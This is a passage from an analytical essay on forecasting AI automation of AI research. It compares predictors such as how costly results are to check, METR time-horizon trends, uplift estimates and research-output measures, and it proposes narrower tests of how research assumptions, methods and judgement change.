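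Two cases cannot establish that the label has no predictive value. To test it properly, researchers could take a few hundred papers from one year, remove the authors' names and all later citations, and have judges classify the papers against a description fixed in advance. They could then compare the labels with what each paper led to. The judges would need to be unfamiliar with the famous papers, and such judges would be hard to find in machine learning. Until someone runs such a test, a forecaster has little reason to give the label much weight.

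### Cost of checking, length of task and measured output

Other predictors are easier to apply, and the simplest is how easily someone can check a result. Estimates of the time and resources a test needs vary less than opinions about a paradigm, and people can make them before an AI system attempts the task. Easy checking is also known to help AI systems learn, because training on checkable rewards works best where a program can grade many attempts.

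METR's latest results fit this well. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found that models usually match or beat skilled people on METR's coding and optimisation tasks. Models did much worse on work that depends on judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. However, Kinniment and colleagues found that models are improving on hard-to-score tasks too, so they are not stuck at their current level on such work.

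When people say that new paradigms are hard, they may also partly mean that new paradigms are hard to test. An hour on one chip may be enough to show that a small change to a training method works. If an idea works only at large scale, as Davidson suspects of some algorithms, testing it may require an enormous training run. An automated researcher could then propose a transformation but lack the compute to find out that it worked.

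But agents do not always succeed at tasks that are easy to check. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports figures from inside OpenAI showing that agents succeeded at 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but failed 75 per cent of complex coding tasks on inference, the software that runs a finished model. People can test such software fairly directly, so something other than the difficulty of checking made those tasks hard.

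Forecasters have relied most on the length of task that a model can finish. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, has models attempt the same tasks, and fits a curve that relates the models' success to the time people took. A model's 50 per cent time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts success half the time. Kinniment and colleagues found that this horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months. It was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. If the trend held for another year, the horizon would grow tenfold, to about 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks.

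This measure does well on the first two conditions, because people can use it to make dated predictions that others can score. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) describes Cotra's January prediction that the longest horizon at the end of 2026 would be about 24 hours, with a range of 15 to 40 hours between the 20th and 80th percentiles. By March, Cotra considered this much too low. It now looks close, although METR has since changed its tasks. The growth rate also held up in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), where allowing for uncertainty in the human times changed the doubling time by less than 10 per cent in every variation. The horizons themselves were less secure, since a systematic error in the human times could shift them by a factor of 2.3.

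However, equal multiples of task length do not represent equal gains in AI ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted the data for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans take. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were barely harder for AI. Moving from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was therefore much easier than moving from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, though both are tenfold increases.

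A task's length also leaves out much of what makes it hard. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5, with a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, always solved about a third of the tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours and always failed another third. METR's tasks are also self-contained, with clear criteria for success, and agents do worse on messier work.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared such time horizons with data from real work at OpenAI and Google. Extrapolating from benchmark scores gave the best models in September a horizon of 26.7 hours at 80 per cent success, which was 133 times OpenAI's internal figure (about 12 minutes) and 177 times Google's (about 9 minutes). The comparison may exaggerate the gap because, as Naam discusses, real work can include tasks that nobody could complete as stated. OpenAI's agents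 still finished 46 per cent of research tasks lasting two to four hours, according to Udinmwen. If both OpenAI figures describe similar work, success falls only slowly as tasks get longer, so length is not the main reason that agents fail. Epoch AI tried six models on its own staff's work in November, and none met its standard for an employee.

A forecaster can also measure research output directly. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (September 2026) tracks lines of code changed, experiments run and an index of its models' capabilities. These measures come closer, to varying degrees, to what people want to forecast. A company can run twice as many experiments and learn little more. OpenAI warned in the same paper that the overall pace of progress would probably not keep up with measures of activity.

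The AI Futures Project prefers to measure uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers, because nobody knows what time horizon would be enough to replace a coding team (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*). The project's method subtracts 1 from the uplift and assumes the remainder keeps doubling at a steady rate, so an uplift of 1.25 would become 1.5, then 2, then 3. The main weakness is that many uplift figures come from programmers' own impressions, which may be too high.

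With any measure of output, it is hard to tell what caused a change. When the pace of Anthropic's progress doubled, METR had to separate AI's contribution from everything else, and its estimate that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the acceleration was a guess. A trend in output is also weak evidence of whether a new method is about to replace the old one. Still, forecasts of output can be checked against events. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, checked their earlier scenario and found that measurable progress had run at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace, which they later revised to about 75 per cent. Nobody can grade a forecast in this way if it predicts only that AI will not transform its field.

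### Narrower questions about R, T and E

Wiggins's three sets of rules can still help if forecasters use them to ask about particular changes instead of whole paradigms.

For R, someone could list the assumptions that a company's leading models share at the start of a year. These might include attention, training by backpropagation, a first stage of predicting text and a second stage of checkable rewards. At the end of the year, assessors would record which items had changed, who or what had proposed each change, and whether it improved performance. Writing the list in advance would keep assessors from redrawing the space in hindsight. The list would miss assumptions that nobody thought to include, and a single year might bring no changes at all. But if agents began to propose replacements for listed items, and the replacements worked, that would be early evidence against a stall.

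For T, the useful question is whether a better research method makes the next improvement come sooner. The Darwin Gödel Machine paper reports a small-scale test of this, in which progress levelled off when only the original agent could make changes. At the scale of a company, b measures nearly the same effect. Estimating it requires separating the effect of better methods from that of more chips, which companies could do by giving older and newer agents the same computing budget and research problem.

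Questions about E matter most in the near term, because people still do most of the judging. OpenAI announced in September that it had an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined tasks under human direction. Its researchers continued to set priorities and decide which ideas to pursue. Suppose such decisions take 20 per cent of a project's time and agents make the rest ten times faster. The project then takes 0.2 + 0.08 = 0.28 of the original time, making it about 3.6 times as fast. Even with much faster agents, the project cannot go more than five times as fast unless the judging speeds up too. Boden's argument that evaluation is harder to automate than generation leads to a similar expectation, and it does not depend on where exploration ends.

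A forecaster could watch for the first AI-designed evaluation that METR's staff find useful, or for a model that reaches the experts' 77 per cent on TASTE. But both tests compare a model with today's specialists, who may resist an unfamiliar idea. It would be more informative to have models and researchers choose separately among proposed experiments, then run a sample of all the proposals, including those the researchers rejected, and see whose choices led to better results.
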